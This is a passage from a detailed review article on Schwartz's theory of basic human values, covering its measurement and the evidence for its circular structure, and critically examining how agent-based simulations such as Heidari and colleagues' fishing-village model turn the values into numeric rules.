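# Schwartz's theory of basic human values as a value vocabulary for artificial agents

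## The theory: ten or nineteen values arranged in a circle

Schwartz's theory of basic human values, from cross-cultural psychology, describes what people find important in life. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, set it out in 1992. He claims that people in all cultures recognise the same ten broad values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and that the same values tend to support or conflict with each other everywhere. People differ in how much weight they give to each. The theory is widely used in psychology and survey research. Computer scientists also use it to describe the motives of artificial agents, which are programs that choose their own actions, such as a simulated villager or an agent that runs on a language model.

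### What a basic value is

Schwartz defines a basic value as a desirable goal that holds across situations, varies in importance and guides a person's choices. Obedience, for instance, can matter to someone at work, at school, in sport and at home. An attitude is narrower because it is an evaluation of one particular thing, such as a tax or a political party. A norm is a rule about what members of a group may, must or must not do, and usually concerns a particular kind of action. A trait holds across situations, as a value does, but it describes how a person regularly thinks, feels and behaves, not what they consider worth pursuing, so a timid man may still value adventure highly.

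Confusing values with attitudes distorts measurements. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, gives the example of a short questionnaire by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, which classifies people as materialists or post-materialists by the goals they choose for their country. When Clarke and colleagues replaced one of those goals, "fighting rising prices", with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs version produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices version produced more when inflation was high. The answers therefore partly reflected current economic conditions rather than deep values.

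Schwartz treats values as beliefs tied to emotion. People who value independence, for example, become agitated when something threatens it. People also use their values as standards for judging actions, policies and other people, mostly without noticing. Schwartz expects a value to come to mind mainly when a decision would serve one value a person cherishes and damage another.

Such decisions are common, because most actions bear on several values at once. For a believer, going to church may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but work against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Whether she goes depends on her value priorities, meaning how important each value is to her relative to the others. The full set of these priorities is her value profile. Milton Rokeach, the psychologist whose work Schwartz adapted, listed 36 values and assumed that a person could rank every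 one above or below every other. Steinert (2023) points out in *Psychology and Value* that Schwartz allows two or more values to be equally important to someone.

### Where the ten values come from

Rokeach had no theory behind his selection, and his list left out tradition and power. Schwartz wanted a reason for each entry, and he looked for the reasons in three requirements that every human society has to meet: satisfying people's biological needs, coordinating their dealings with one another, and ensuring that groups survive and their members fare reasonably well. To pursue these goals together, people must be able to talk about them, and on this account values are the ideas they use to do so.

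A single value can come from more than one requirement. Conformity comes from the needs of interaction and group survival, both of which depend on people restraining impulses that would hurt others. Self-direction comes from the organism's need for mastery and the need for some autonomy when dealing with other people. Because every society faces the same requirements, Schwartz expects every society to recognise the resulting values, though societies may rate them differently.

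The derivation makes each of the ten values plausible but does not prove that there must be exactly ten. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz concedes that no test can settle whether a list of values is complete, but he offers supporting evidence. Researchers in 18 countries added survey items for locally important values that they thought the list might lack. The new items correlated with the existing values to which the researchers had assigned them, and no eleventh value emerged. However, in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) found that survey questions about health did not cluster with any form of security, and they suggest that health may be a separate value whose meaning varies between cultures.

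The same 2012 article divided the ten values into nineteen narrower ones. The table follows the overview in Schwartz (2021), *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, with the goals slightly shortened. The table's first column lists the four higher-order values, the broad groups the others fall into.

| Higher-order value | Ten original values | Nineteen refined values |
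|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence: the welfare of people with whom one has frequent contact | Benevolence–dependability: being a reliable member of one's group; Benevolence–caring: devotion to the welfare of its members |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism: understanding, tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Universalism–tolerance: accepting people unlike oneself; Universalism–concern: equality, justice and protection for all; Universalism–nature: preserving the natural environment |
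| Border of self-transcendence and conservation | No separate value (its survey items belonged to tradition) | Humility: recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things |
| Conservation | Conformity: restraint of impulses and actions likely to upset others or violate social expectations | Conformity–interpersonal: not upsetting or harming others; Conformity–rules: compliance with rules, laws and formal obligations |
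| Conservation | Tradition: respect for and acceptance of the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Tradition: preserving cultural, family or religious traditions |
| Conservation | Security: safety, harmony and stability of society, relationships and self | Security–societal: a safe and stable society; Security–personal: safety in one's immediate environment |
| Border of conservation and self-enhancement | No separate value (formerly part of power) | Face: security and power through keeping up one's public image |
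| Self-enhancement | Power: control or dominance over people and resources | Power–resources: control of material and social resources; Power–dominance: control over people |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement: personal success by social standards of competence | Achievement: unchanged |
| Border of self-enhancement and openness to change | Hedonism: pleasure and sensuous gratification for oneself | Hedonism: unchanged |
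| Openness to change | Stimulation: excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation: unchanged |
| Openness to change | Self-direction: independent thought and action | Self-direction–action: freedom to determine one's own actions; Self-direction–thought: freedom to cultivate one's own ideas and abilities |

Three values lie on borders because each has two possible motives. Humility can come from concern for others (self-transcendence) or from compliance with their expectations (conservation). Face involves power, since prestige helps to control people, and security, since guarding a reputation protects against humiliation. Hedonism is self-interested, like achievement, and open to experience, like stimulation. Many researchers place it with openness to change, and it lay closer to openness in about two thirds of survey samples.

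### Once round the circle

The table's rows roughly follow the order of the value circle, which psychologists also call the circumplex, and the last row leads back to the first. The order within a row is looser. One action can usually serve two adjacent values, but usually not two opposed values, which sit on opposite sides of the circle.

Self-direction sits next to stimulation because someone who defies an authority acts independently and probably gets some excitement out of it. Hedonism follows because excitement is close to pleasure, and then achievement, because pleasure for oneself is close to success for oneself. Achievement and power both concern social esteem, but Schwartz separates them by scale. Achievement is about performing well in concrete dealings with others, while power is about holding a dominant position in the wider social system. After power come face and then security,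 because control over people and resources is one way to ward off threats. Security, tradition and conformity all preserve an existing order. Conformity borders on benevolence because both make people cooperative, though the benevolent person wants others to do well and the conforming person wants to avoid trouble. Universalism extends the concern for one's own group to everybody and to nature. Its tolerant side requires the same intellectual openness as self-direction, which completes the circle.

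Tradition and conformity are close neighbours because both involve subordinating the self to outside expectations. In conformity these expectations come from parents, teachers or bosses and may soon change, while in tradition they come from religious and cultural customs laid down in the past. A daughter who keeps a religious fast that her parents also expect of her acts on both values. The ten-value circle puts the two in a single wedge, with tradition on the outside because it conflicts more strongly with the opposing values. In the nineteen-value version, tradition has its own place between conformity to rules and societal security, although Schwartz and colleagues consider the outer position equally plausible.

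Achievement and benevolence lie on different sides of the circle because, Schwartz argues, seeking success for oneself is likely to get in the way of helping people who need one's help. A student who spends the night before an exam on her own revision cannot spend it explaining the material to a struggling friend. Her revision fits well with pursuing power, though, because good results may later bring her position and authority that may in turn bring further success. Achievement and benevolence conflict within a single act, but she can still help the friend next week. Schwartz says people do pursue competing values, through different acts at different times and in different settings.

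Two broader contrasts also shape the circle. The first is between values that mainly concern outcomes for oneself (power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction) and those that mainly concern outcomes for others or for institutions (benevolence, tradition and conformity). Security and universalism concern both. The second contrast is about anxiety. People pursue security, conformity, tradition and power partly to protect themselves against threats and uncertainty, while hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism and benevolence express growth and come more easily to people free of anxiety. Achievement belongs to both groups, because success can ease worry about one's standing and also confirm one's abilities.

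Schwartz found broad support for this circular arrangement in samples from 67 nations. However, the circle shows the distances between values only roughly, and the value directly opposite another is not necessarily the one that conflicts with it most.

### A continuum with movable borders

Schwartz saw the circle of values as a continuum from the beginning. He compared it to the continuum of colours, in which red passes into orange without a line between them, and wrote in 1992 that "our theory-based partitioning of the space is arbitrary". A researcher may therefore divide the circle into two parts (growth and self-protection), four, ten or nineteen, whichever suits the question. According to Schwartz and colleagues, however, every study that had used the theory by 2012 treated the ten values as separate.

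Narrower values are useful because a broad value can hide differences within it. A study in Italy, Spain and Germany asked people whether immigration had bad consequences. Concern for the security of society strongly predicted that they would say yes, but concern for personal security did not predict it at all. A single security score would have blended the two. Self-direction also has two parts, independence of thought and independence of action. It correlates with openness, one of the five broad personality traits psychologists measure, but a reanalysis of one data set traced the correlation to independence of thought alone.

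Schwartz and colleagues arrived at nineteen values by looking for separable parts in the definitions of the original ten, then checking these candidates against maps of how survey answers had clustered in 344 samples from 83 countries. Stimulation remained a single value because the answers did not separate its three proposed parts, excitement, novelty and challenge. They added humility because several of the tradition questions turned out to measure it, although it was not in the definition of tradition. The case for separating dependability from caring was weak, but the team kept the distinction for a further test with a new questionnaire.

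Because the borders between values can be moved, a question written for one value often partly measures the value next to it, so scores for adjacent values overlap. Narrower definitions were meant to reduce this overlap, and they allow more uniform questions, but no way of dividing a continuum removes it altogether.

### The two questionnaires

The Schwartz Value Survey, the older of Schwartz's two main instruments, lists 56 or 57 abstract terms, each with a short explanation, such as "SOCIAL JUSTICE (correcting injustice, care for the weak)". Respondents rate how important each is as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). They first pick their most and least important values, then rate the rest against those two. This method assumes that people have already put their values into abstract words and can report them, and respondents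 with little schooling found the survey difficult.

The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) uses short portraits of people instead of abstract value terms. Each portrait describes what matters to a person, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". For example, "It is important to her to have a good time" represents hedonism. Researchers infer respondents' values from the portraits they say resemble them. The PVQ has a 40-item form, a 21-item form for the European Social Survey, and a revised form, the PVQ-RR, with 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each of the nineteen values. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch analyzed answers from 53,472 people and found that the PVQ-RR measured 15 of the values reliably in the vast majority of groups and two more in most.

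Neither instrument mentions a setting, in keeping with the idea that values hold across situations. To measure what someone values in a particular setting, such as work, researchers can change the instructions, and the resulting priorities may differ somewhat from the person's general ones.

Some people rate nearly every value highly, so researchers often subtract each person's average rating from each of their ratings, a step called centring. The centred scores show how important each value is relative to the person's other values. For example, someone who averages 5 and rates security 6 and tradition 4 scores +1 for security and −1 for tradition, as does someone who averages 3 and rates them 4 and 2.

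### What agent builders hoped to get

The theory appeals to people who have to give motives to a program because it offers a finite list of values that everyone shares, with individuals differing only in their priorities. *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) therefore represents an agent's motivation as ten weights, one for each value. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026), which compares the choices of eight AI models, gives exhaustive coverage as its first reason for using the theory, followed by the defined relations between values and the validation across cultures. "Exhaustive" is a stronger claim than Schwartz makes, since he calls the ten values "probably comprehensive" of the major orientations. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, also relies on the theory's cross-cultural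 recognition and on the circle. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) proposes using the values to build utility functions, formulas that score an outcome by how well it serves an agent's values. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a test for AI agents, uses the oppositions between values to design tasks in which an agent has to give up one legitimate goal for another.

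## What it means for two values to be opposed

Several of these projects use the oppositions between values as well as the list, and "opposed" can mean four things. Calling achievement and benevolence opposed could mean that holding both is logically inconsistent, or that a single action rarely serves both. It could also mean that people who rate achievement highly tend to rate benevolence low, or that when achievement becomes more important to a person, benevolence becomes less important to them. Schwartz's claim is about single actions, and he expects the negative correlation across people and the shift within a person to follow from it.

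### Logic and single actions

Opposed values do not logically contradict each other, and Schwartz does not say that they do. Even the claim that a single action serves one at the expense of the other has exceptions. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009), in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, give the example of winning money for oneself and others in a game, which serves both achievement and benevolence. They also point out that many energy-saving measures save money, even if people automatically see them as a sacrifice for the common good.

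Skimina and Cieciuch tested the claim about single actions directly in *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*. They used experience sampling, in which people report what they are doing at various moments of their daily lives, to record which values were guiding 374 participants in 13,873 acts. The values formed the circle for acts that people had chosen to do, but not for other acts. This fits Schwartz's account, in which values conflict when people decide between courses of action, but it also limits the claim, since much of an ordinary day consists of things people have to do.

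The values that mattered most to participants from moment to moment also differed substantially from their general priorities. Skimina and Cieciuch conclude that the situation influences these momentary priorities more than the general ranking does. A nurse who ranks self-direction first in a questionnaire may therefore spend most of her shift on acts that serve conformity and benevolence.

### A map made from correlations

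Most of the evidence for the circle comes from correlations across people. Researchers calculate how strongly people's ratings of each pair of values correlate, which gives 171 correlations for nineteen values. They then use multidimensional scaling, in which a computer places a point for each value on a flat surface and moves the points until values with high correlations lie close together and values with low correlations lie far apart. The resulting map rarely fits the correlations exactly, and a figure called stress measures the remaining error.

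Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) drew such maps from answers to the PVQ-RR questionnaire. Local researchers collected the answers in 49 cultural groups between 2017 and 2020, using 32 language versions. The groups ranged from 226 people in Romania to 6,867 in the United States. Most were convenience samples, and in twelve the average age was below 23. When Schwartz and Cieciuch pooled the correlations with equal weight for each group, the nineteen values appeared around the circle in exactly the predicted order.

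They then rotated each group's own map to match the pooled map as closely as possible, and calculated a congruence coefficient for each of the two dimensions. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, anything above 0.90 counts as a match, and anything below 0.85 counts as a clear mismatch. On the first dimension, which separates personal from social values, the average was 0.964 and all 49 groups matched. On the second, which largely separates growth from self-protection, the average was 0.930 and 40 groups matched, while Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below 0.85.

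These are good results, but a high coefficient means only that a group's map resembles the average map, not that all nineteen values kept their places in that group. The procedure also slightly favored the theory in some cases, because the authors started the program from nineteen evenly spaced points on a circle when it would not run from its usual starting point.

The second dimension fitted better in more developed societies. Its congruence correlated at 0.48 with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. Earlier studies with older questionnaires found the same tendency, and critics have used it to question whether the circle is universal. Schwartz and Cieciuch argue that the tendency arises because development gives people more autonomy to choose goals of growth and self-expression. If they are right, the contrast between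 growth and self-protection depends partly on how people live.

The choice of questionnaire matters too. Fischer had earlier compared 53 samples of teachers using the Schwartz Value Survey and found an average congruence of only 0.525 for the ten values. With the PVQ-RR it was 0.953. Schwartz and Cieciuch take this as proof that their questionnaire is better. That is plausible, but a good part of the evidence for a clear circle within each country then depends on one questionnaire.

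Some values on the map were measured less reliably than others. Cronbach's alpha, a common check, measures how consistently people answer the questions meant for one value. The researchers wanted an alpha of at least 0.60 for each of the nineteen values. Humility averaged 0.47 and reached the threshold in only 4 of the 49 groups, while personal security reached it in 16. The researchers suspect that people may never answer the humility questions consistently, because similar questions cannot capture both of its motives. Humility still appeared where they expected it, between conservation and self-transcendence. The four higher-order values were much more reliable, with an average alpha of 0.84.

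### The order of the values and the distances between them

Schwartz and Cieciuch state that the theory "makes no assumption about the distances between values" on the map and fixes only their order. On their pooled map, the values were unevenly spaced. Values within the same higher-order value lay somewhat closer together, and face and humility lay in the two widest gaps. Societal security lay nearer the centre than the others because it correlated more positively with universalism than its place on the circle would suggest. Both values involve concern for society at large.

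The theory predicts that two values are less compatible the further apart they lie on the circle, but it doesn't specify how much less. For instance, we can't use it to determine whether power conflicts twice as much with universalism as with self-direction. Placing the ten values at equal intervals of 36 degrees and calculating conflicts from the angles adds an assumption that isn't part of the theory.

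### What centring does to the correlations

Schwartz and Cieciuch centred the ratings before drawing their maps, and centring by itself produces negative correlations. Once someone's average has been subtracted, their scores on all k values add up to zero. The same holds for every respondent, so the sum does not vary between people and its variance is zero. But the variance of a sum also equals the variances of its parts plus the covariances of all the pairs. If every value has the same variance σ², and r is the average correlation between two values, then

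0 = kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ², and therefore r = −1/(k − 1).

When values are centred, the average correlation between them has to be −0.11 for ten values and −0.06 for nineteen. For two values it would be −1, whatever people answered. A correlation of −0.11 between two of ten centred values is not evidence that they are opposed, because unrelated ratings would give the same figure after centring.

Uncentred ratings look very different. In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) calculated the 45 correlations between the ten values in six samples.

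| Sample | Questionnaire | Share of positive correlations | Lowest correlation | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 327 British psychology students | Schwartz Value Survey | 100% | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 69 British students | PVQ, 40 items | 89% | −0.16 | 0.24 |
| 2,261 British residents | PVQ, 21 items | 96% | −0.03 | 0.24 |
| 151 adults in the United States | PVQ, 40 items | 76% | −0.24 | 0.20 |
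| 75 Iranian students | PVQ, 40 items | 89% | −0.33 | 0.16 |
| 54,673 residents of 29 European countries | PVQ, 21 items | 98% | −0.04 | 0.27 |

In the European sample, no two values had a correlation below −0.04. People who rated power highly were hardly less likely than others to rate universalism highly. Opposed values generally have a weak positive correlation or none, while adjacent values have a stronger one. The circle still appears because the kind of scaling Borg and Bardi used depends only on the rank order of the correlations, so adding 0.3 to every correlation would leave the map unchanged.

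Borg and Bardi found the circle in all six samples, with both centred and uncentred ratings. Centring made it rounder. When they forced the ten values of the European sample onto a perfect circle, the stress was 0.045 for centred ratings and 0.101 for uncentred ones. So centring creates many of the negative correlations, but not the circle itself.

Uncentred ratings are also biased, because some people tend to agree with any questionnaire item, which pushes all the correlations upwards. Schwartz defends centring for this reason and because he thinks trade-offs between values influence behaviour, so researchers should measure relative importance. Borg and Bardi reply that a person's average rating may be informative, since someone who rates many values highly may really be guided more by values. In the European sample, the average rating correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction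 in life, but people who agree with everything could also produce that correlation. Borg and Bardi leave open whether researchers should centre.

Using centred rather than raw scores can reverse a finding. People who rated security higher reported slightly more sense of direction (a correlation of 0.07), but people who rated it higher relative to their other values, which is what the centred score measures, reported slightly less (−0.08).

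### Comparing one culture with another

Opposition is a relation between values, so researchers can study it across cultures even where they cannot compare how important a value is. They test whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way everywhere, a property called measurement invariance, which has three levels. Configural invariance means that the same questions belong to the same values in every group. Metric invariance also requires that the same difference in how strongly people hold a value produces the same difference in their answers in every group. Scalar invariance also requires that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to.

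When a questionnaire has metric but not scalar invariance, its scores from different countries are like readings from thermometers with degrees of the same size but different zero points. Researchers can compare how a value relates to behaviour in each country, but not the countries' average scores. Suppose people in one country think it rude to deny being helpful, and everyone there adds half a point to the portraits for benevolence. The national average rises, although nobody values benevolence more. The correlation between benevolence and volunteering stays the same, because adding a constant to everybody's score does not change a correlation. Centring would not correct the average, because the habit affects only some portraits.

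Schwartz and Cieciuch found metric invariance across all 49 groups for self-transcendence, openness to change and conservation. Self-enhancement came close, after they allowed for pairs of questions with very similar meanings, such as having ambitions and being successful. Scalar invariance failed for all four higher-order values. Their data therefore support comparing how values relate to each other or to behaviour across groups, but not claims such as "Germans value security more than Brazilians do". They think scalar invariance may hold for smaller sets of countries, but anyone comparing averages would have to test for it.

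The medians of the 49 groups' centred averages still give a rough picture of the ranking within groups. The two forms of benevolence come first, with caring at 0.79 and dependability at 0.73. Next are self-direction in action (0.60) and in thought (0.58), then concern for equality and justice (0.50). Achievement and face are close to zero, the average person's midpoint. Tradition is much lower, at −0.72, and power comes last, at −1.33 for resources and −1.40 for dominance. An earlier study of the ten values in 62 countries found a similar ranking.

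Benevolence and power lie on different sides of the circle, and in the ranking benevolence averages more than two points higher on a six-point scale. Someone who values power much more than most people do may therefore still rate benevolence above power.

### Trade-offs within one person

A pattern across people may not hold within any one person. For example, good typists are both faster and more accurate than poor ones, but each typist makes more mistakes when speeding up. Researchers study individuals using unfolding, a form of scaling that puts people and values on the same map. The higher someone rates a value, the closer their point should be to that value's point. If the circle describes individuals, a person whose point is near achievement should be far from benevolence and at intermediate distances from the values in between.

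Borg and Bardi, working with Schwartz, had earlier applied unfolding to centred ratings from the first five samples in the table above. In each sample the values formed a circle and the people lay scattered inside it. With uncentred ratings, they needed a third dimension, which mainly reflected how high a person's ratings were overall. The values still lay almost entirely on a flat disc, largely in the predicted order. This is fairly strong evidence that the circle describes individual value profiles, because unfolding does not assume a circle. Borg and Bardi warn that ratings must be converted into distances with care, because subtracting them from a very large number gives a perfect fit for any data, with the values in a ring and everyone in the middle.

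Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, consider the usual evidence for the circle a simplification, because most of it concerns differences between people in their general priorities. They distinguish these priorities from the values that guide someone at a given moment. They examined both between and within people, and found the circle to some degree, but with deviations. The fit can also differ between individuals. Daniel, Döring and Cieciuch, in *Development of intraindividual value structures in middle childhood*, used unfolding to estimate how closely each child's values followed the circle. They expected the structure to develop as children came to understand their own values better.

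Unfolding describes a person's priorities at one time, so it cannot show that a gain for one value causes a loss for another. Maio and colleagues tested for this effect in the first of five experiments. They asked 175 students at Cardiff University to rank sixteen values, four from each higher-order value. Most of the students then saw an invented ranking, supposedly their university's average, that put one of the four groups at the top. They read an explanation of what the ranking implied about students there, then wrote their own. A control group memorised terms from a text about memory. Finally, everyone ranked sixteen other values.

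Among students who had seen self-transcendence values at the top, self-transcendence values rose an average of 2.34 places in the ranking and self-enhancement values fell 2.60. Openness to change (−0.13) and conservation (0.38), which lie at right angles to these two on the circle, did not change significantly compared with the control group. The other three experimental groups showed the same pattern around the circle.

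In a ranking, one value can rise only if another falls. Maio and colleagues admit this, but reply that it cannot explain which values fell. If the other three groups of values had shared the 2.34-place loss equally, each would have dropped by 0.78 places. Instead, the whole loss fell on the opposed values. A more serious weakness is that the students might have followed the hint about what their peers valued. Maio and colleagues themselves call the procedure heavy-handed, and they measured the change only shortly afterwards.

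### Opposed values in behaviour

If opposition between values matters for action, it should show in what people do. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, compared values with common, recurrent behaviours in three studies. The behaviours related to each other in a structure similar to that of the values, as the theory predicts. But the link between a value and the behaviour that expresses it was strong only for stimulation and tradition. It was moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

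Bardi and Schwartz attribute these differences partly to norms. Where everyone is under pressure to be helpful, people who care little about benevolence help too, so their behaviour reveals little about their values. Achievement and benevolence, a standard example of opposed values, are among the values that predict everyday behaviour least. In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues argue that the usual weak to moderate correlations hide the fact that a value relates more closely to behaviour in people who consider it very important.

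The other four experiments by Maio and colleagues tested whether merely bringing a value to mind (priming) makes people act less on an opposed one. In one, 58 students unscrambled sentences containing words for security, self-direction or clothing, and then worked with a leaky pen and sticky crayons. The security group cleaned up or asked for a new pen earlier than the self-direction group. In another, 60 students memorised similar words and then answered quiz questions. The self-direction group wanted to learn 46% of the answers they did not know, compared with 36% in the control group and 24% in the security group. In both experiments, the two value groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group in a two-sided test.

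In an experiment with 116 students, words for tradition made participants more modest about their negative traits than the control group, and words for stimulation made them less modest. Neither set of words affected how participants rated their positive traits.

The clearest results came from achievement and benevolence. Of 112 students, some memorised words related to achievement, some memorised words related to benevolence, and a control group memorised names of food. They then spent five minutes finding words in a grid of letters, and afterwards the researcher asked them to volunteer for unpaid experiments. Compared with the control group, the achievement group found more words (by 0.88 standard deviations) and offered less time (by 0.60). The benevolence group offered more time (by 0.98) and found somewhat fewer words (by 0.37), though this last difference was not quite significant.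 Students could do well at the puzzle and still offer to help, so Maio and colleagues explain the opposition by a shift in what the person was aiming at, rather than by one action ruling out the other.

These effects are surprisingly large for a memory task with a few words, and psychologists have since failed to replicate several well-known priming experiments. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, 2023), a meta-analysis of such studies, gives some support to the explanation by motives. It found that the effects of words for behaviour, such as "achieve", depended more on people's goals than the effects of primes such as money or national symbols did. But all the participants in Maio and colleagues' experiments were British undergraduates, and none of the priming experiments included values at right angles to the ones tested. If another group had memorised words for security, Maio and colleagues could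 have checked whether helpfulness falls only when people think about achievement, or whenever they think about something other than helping.

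## Value importance as numbers in a simulated agent

A programmer who wants simulated people to act on Schwartz's values has to be more exact than the psychology is, and specify a number for each value, a rule about which numbers can occur together, and a rule that turns the numbers into a choice. Heidari, Jensen and Dignum set out all three for agent-based simulations in their 2018 preprint, *Simulations with Values*. These simulations are computer models in which many simulated individuals decide and interact, producing the society's behaviour. They complain that earlier modellers had each translated the values "according to their taste".

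In their framework, each of the ten values gets an importance from 0 to 100, which represents how often the agent needs to satisfy that value. At 100 the agent tries to satisfy it constantly, and at 0 the value has no effect. This differs from Schwartz, whose respondents rate how much a value matters to them, not how often they have to act on it. For example, a man can care deeply about loyalty to his friends but need to prove it only once in ten years.

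### Which agents can exist

Heidari and colleagues number the values in order around the circle: universalism, self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, tradition, conformity and benevolence, which is next to universalism. Two rules then limit the importance an agent can give each value, and both depend on a constant c, which the modeller sets between 1 and 100.

- The neighbour rule: two values that lie d steps apart on the circle may differ by at most d × c.
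- The sum rule: two opposed values, five steps apart, must add up to between 100 − c/2 and 100 + c/2.

The preprint recommends c = 20. If an agent's universalism is 70, its self-direction and benevolence must lie between 50 and 90, and stimulation and conformity, two steps away, must be at least 30. The neighbour rule barely limits values further round the circle. The sum rule confines power, directly opposite universalism, to between 20 and 40, while the neighbour rule alone would not limit it at all.

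An agent cannot rate both security and self-direction at 80, because the two add up to 160 and the limit is 110. Even the loosest setting, c = 100, raises the limit only to 150. Yet a woman may want a safe neighbourhood and a reliable pension and also insist on running her own business. Schwartz's theory allows this, since he says that people pursue competing values through different acts at different times. The sum rule also excludes someone who cares little about either value and rates both at 20.

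This is far from survey data. If universalism is spread evenly from 10 to 90 across a population of agents, and power takes any permitted value with equal probability, the correlation between the two is −0.97. In Borg and Bardi's European sample, no correlation fell below −0.04 before centring.

Centring brings the data closer to the rule. When c is 20, each opposed pair must add up to between 90 and 110, so an agent's average importance always lies between 45 and 55, and the framework in effect works with centred scores. But centred scores do not have to balance within each pair. For example, the typical centred scores that Schwartz and Cieciuch found in 49 groups can be converted by setting the average at 50 and counting one point of their six-point scale as 20. Caring for one's group then comes to about 66 and achievement to about 50, for a sum of 116. Concern for equality and justice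 comes to 60 and power over resources to about 23, for a sum of 83. The sum rule would reject both pairs, and so exclude a fairly ordinary person. But this result depends on the conversion. If one point counted as only 10, the sums would be 108 and 92, and both pairs would pass.

The neighbour rule is easier to defend. Adjacent values correlate more strongly than distant ones, and a limit on their difference expresses this loosely. But the psychological finding is only a tendency, while the rule excludes some individuals entirely, such as an agent with achievement at 80 and power at 50. The constant c also controls both how similar neighbours are and how strictly opposites exclude each other, though the two need not go together. At c = 1, every value has to stay within three points of 50, so no agent can have strong priorities.

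Both rules count steps around Schwartz's ten-value circle and treat every step as the same length, although the theory fixes only the order of the values. This causes a problem with tradition, which shares a wedge with conformity in Schwartz's circle. Heidari and colleagues give tradition its own place between security and conformity, so its exact opposite is stimulation, and hedonism is opposite conformity. However, their example of a conflict is tradition against hedonism, which the sum rule doesn't cover. An agent may hold both at 65, whereas two exact opposites can't both exceed 55. The preprint lets modellers set other distances as they prefer, but distances taken from survey correlations would have a better basis.

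### Tanks that drain and refill

Importance alone does not tell an agent what to do next. For this Heidari and colleagues borrow a mechanism from a simulation of overcrowding by Dörner and colleagues. Every value has a tank, and the level in the tank, from 0 to 100, shows how far the agent has satisfied that value. Each tank loses 5 points per time step. An action that serves the value refills the tank by

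(100 − importance) × the action's weight,

where a larger weight stands for a more consequential action. Buying a house has a larger weight than buying an ice cream. The agent attends to the value with the greatest urgency, which the preprint calls its priority:

urgency = 100 × (importance − level) / importance.

The importance therefore also serves as a threshold. Urgency is zero when the level equals the importance, and 100 when the tank is empty.

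With an action weight of 1, a single action fills a tank from its threshold to the top. A value with importance 80 gains 20 points, which drain away in four steps, so the agent has to act on it every fourth step. A value with importance 20 gains 80 points, which last sixteen steps. At importance 100 the gain is zero, so the agent keeps trying to satisfy the value and never succeeds.

Dividing by the importance has a less obvious effect: an agent puts a minor value before a major one once it has neglected the minor one for long enough. If two tanks are both ten points below their thresholds, the urgency is 12.5 for a value with importance 80 and 50 for a value with importance 20. This fits the authors' argument that an employee of a charity also does things for the sake of power, only less often than the head of a multinational company.

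The preprint's formula selects the value with the smallest score, but the accompanying text calls for the value with the highest priority, and the emptiest tank has the largest score. Taken literally, the formula would send agents back to whatever value they had just satisfied. The text leaves little doubt that the formula should select the largest score.

If two values are almost equally urgent, the agent considers actions that serve either one. It then chooses among these actions using its goals, norms or whatever else the modeller has added.

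Schwartz's definition of a value does not include a level of satisfaction, so the tank is an addition to the theory. It is useful because it gives an agent a reason to do different things at different times. The agent's momentary priorities shift, as those of Skimina and Cieciuch's participants did, but for a different reason, since the tanks respond only to the agent's recent actions and not to its situation.

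The tanks also make the sum rule look unnecessary. An agent with security and self-direction both at 80 would have to act on each value every fourth step, which leaves half its steps for other things. It could pursue independence one day and safety the next, much as Schwartz describes.

The tank formulas do not include the circle's main claim, which is about which values a single action can serve together. An action fills only the tank of the value for which the agent chose it. An agent who becomes a ship's captain out of universalism gains nothing for power, even if the job brings authority, and an act of kindness neither fills the tank for universalism nor lowers the one for achievement. Heidari and colleagues say that actions for compatible values might support each other, and that an action rarely serves both a value and its opposite, but they use the circle only to restrict the importances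 that agents can give their values.

*A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (2019) applies the idea of conflict to actions instead, which is closer to Schwartz's account. Its agents also have a satisfaction level for each value that falls over time, but the model assumes that an agent does not pursue conflicting values in a single action. Other agents' actions can also lower these levels. If one agent pollutes a river, satisfaction drops for every agent that values the environment. An agent tries to choose actions that raise the levels of its values and lower as few of them as possible.

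### A fishing village

Heidari and colleagues tested their framework in a simulated fishing village. Each time step is roughly a week, and four steps make a month. Once a month, adults choose a job, such as fisher, teacher, factory worker or employee of a company outside the village. Every week, adults and the elderly decide whether to donate to the council and whether to organise or attend a social event, which can be free or commercial. The council divides its money between the school, the factory and the care services. Residents may move away if they have no home and at least half of their values are below the threshold.

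The agents have only four values, power, universalism, self-direction and tradition, and the other six are set to zero. The sum rule then only requires the opposite value to be at least 50. The neighbour rule cannot apply to the missing values, since otherwise power at 80 could not be next to security at 0.

In one run, power had an importance of 80 and universalism 30, and in another, power had 20 and universalism 70. Self-direction and tradition stayed at 50 in both. Choosing a job had a weight of 1, organising an event 2, and attending an event or deciding about a donation 0.2. The table shows how many points each action then adds to a tank that loses 5 points a week.

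| Importance of the value | Job (once a month) | Organising an event | Attending an event or deciding on a donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | fills the tank | 16 |
| 30 | 70 | fills the tank | 14 |
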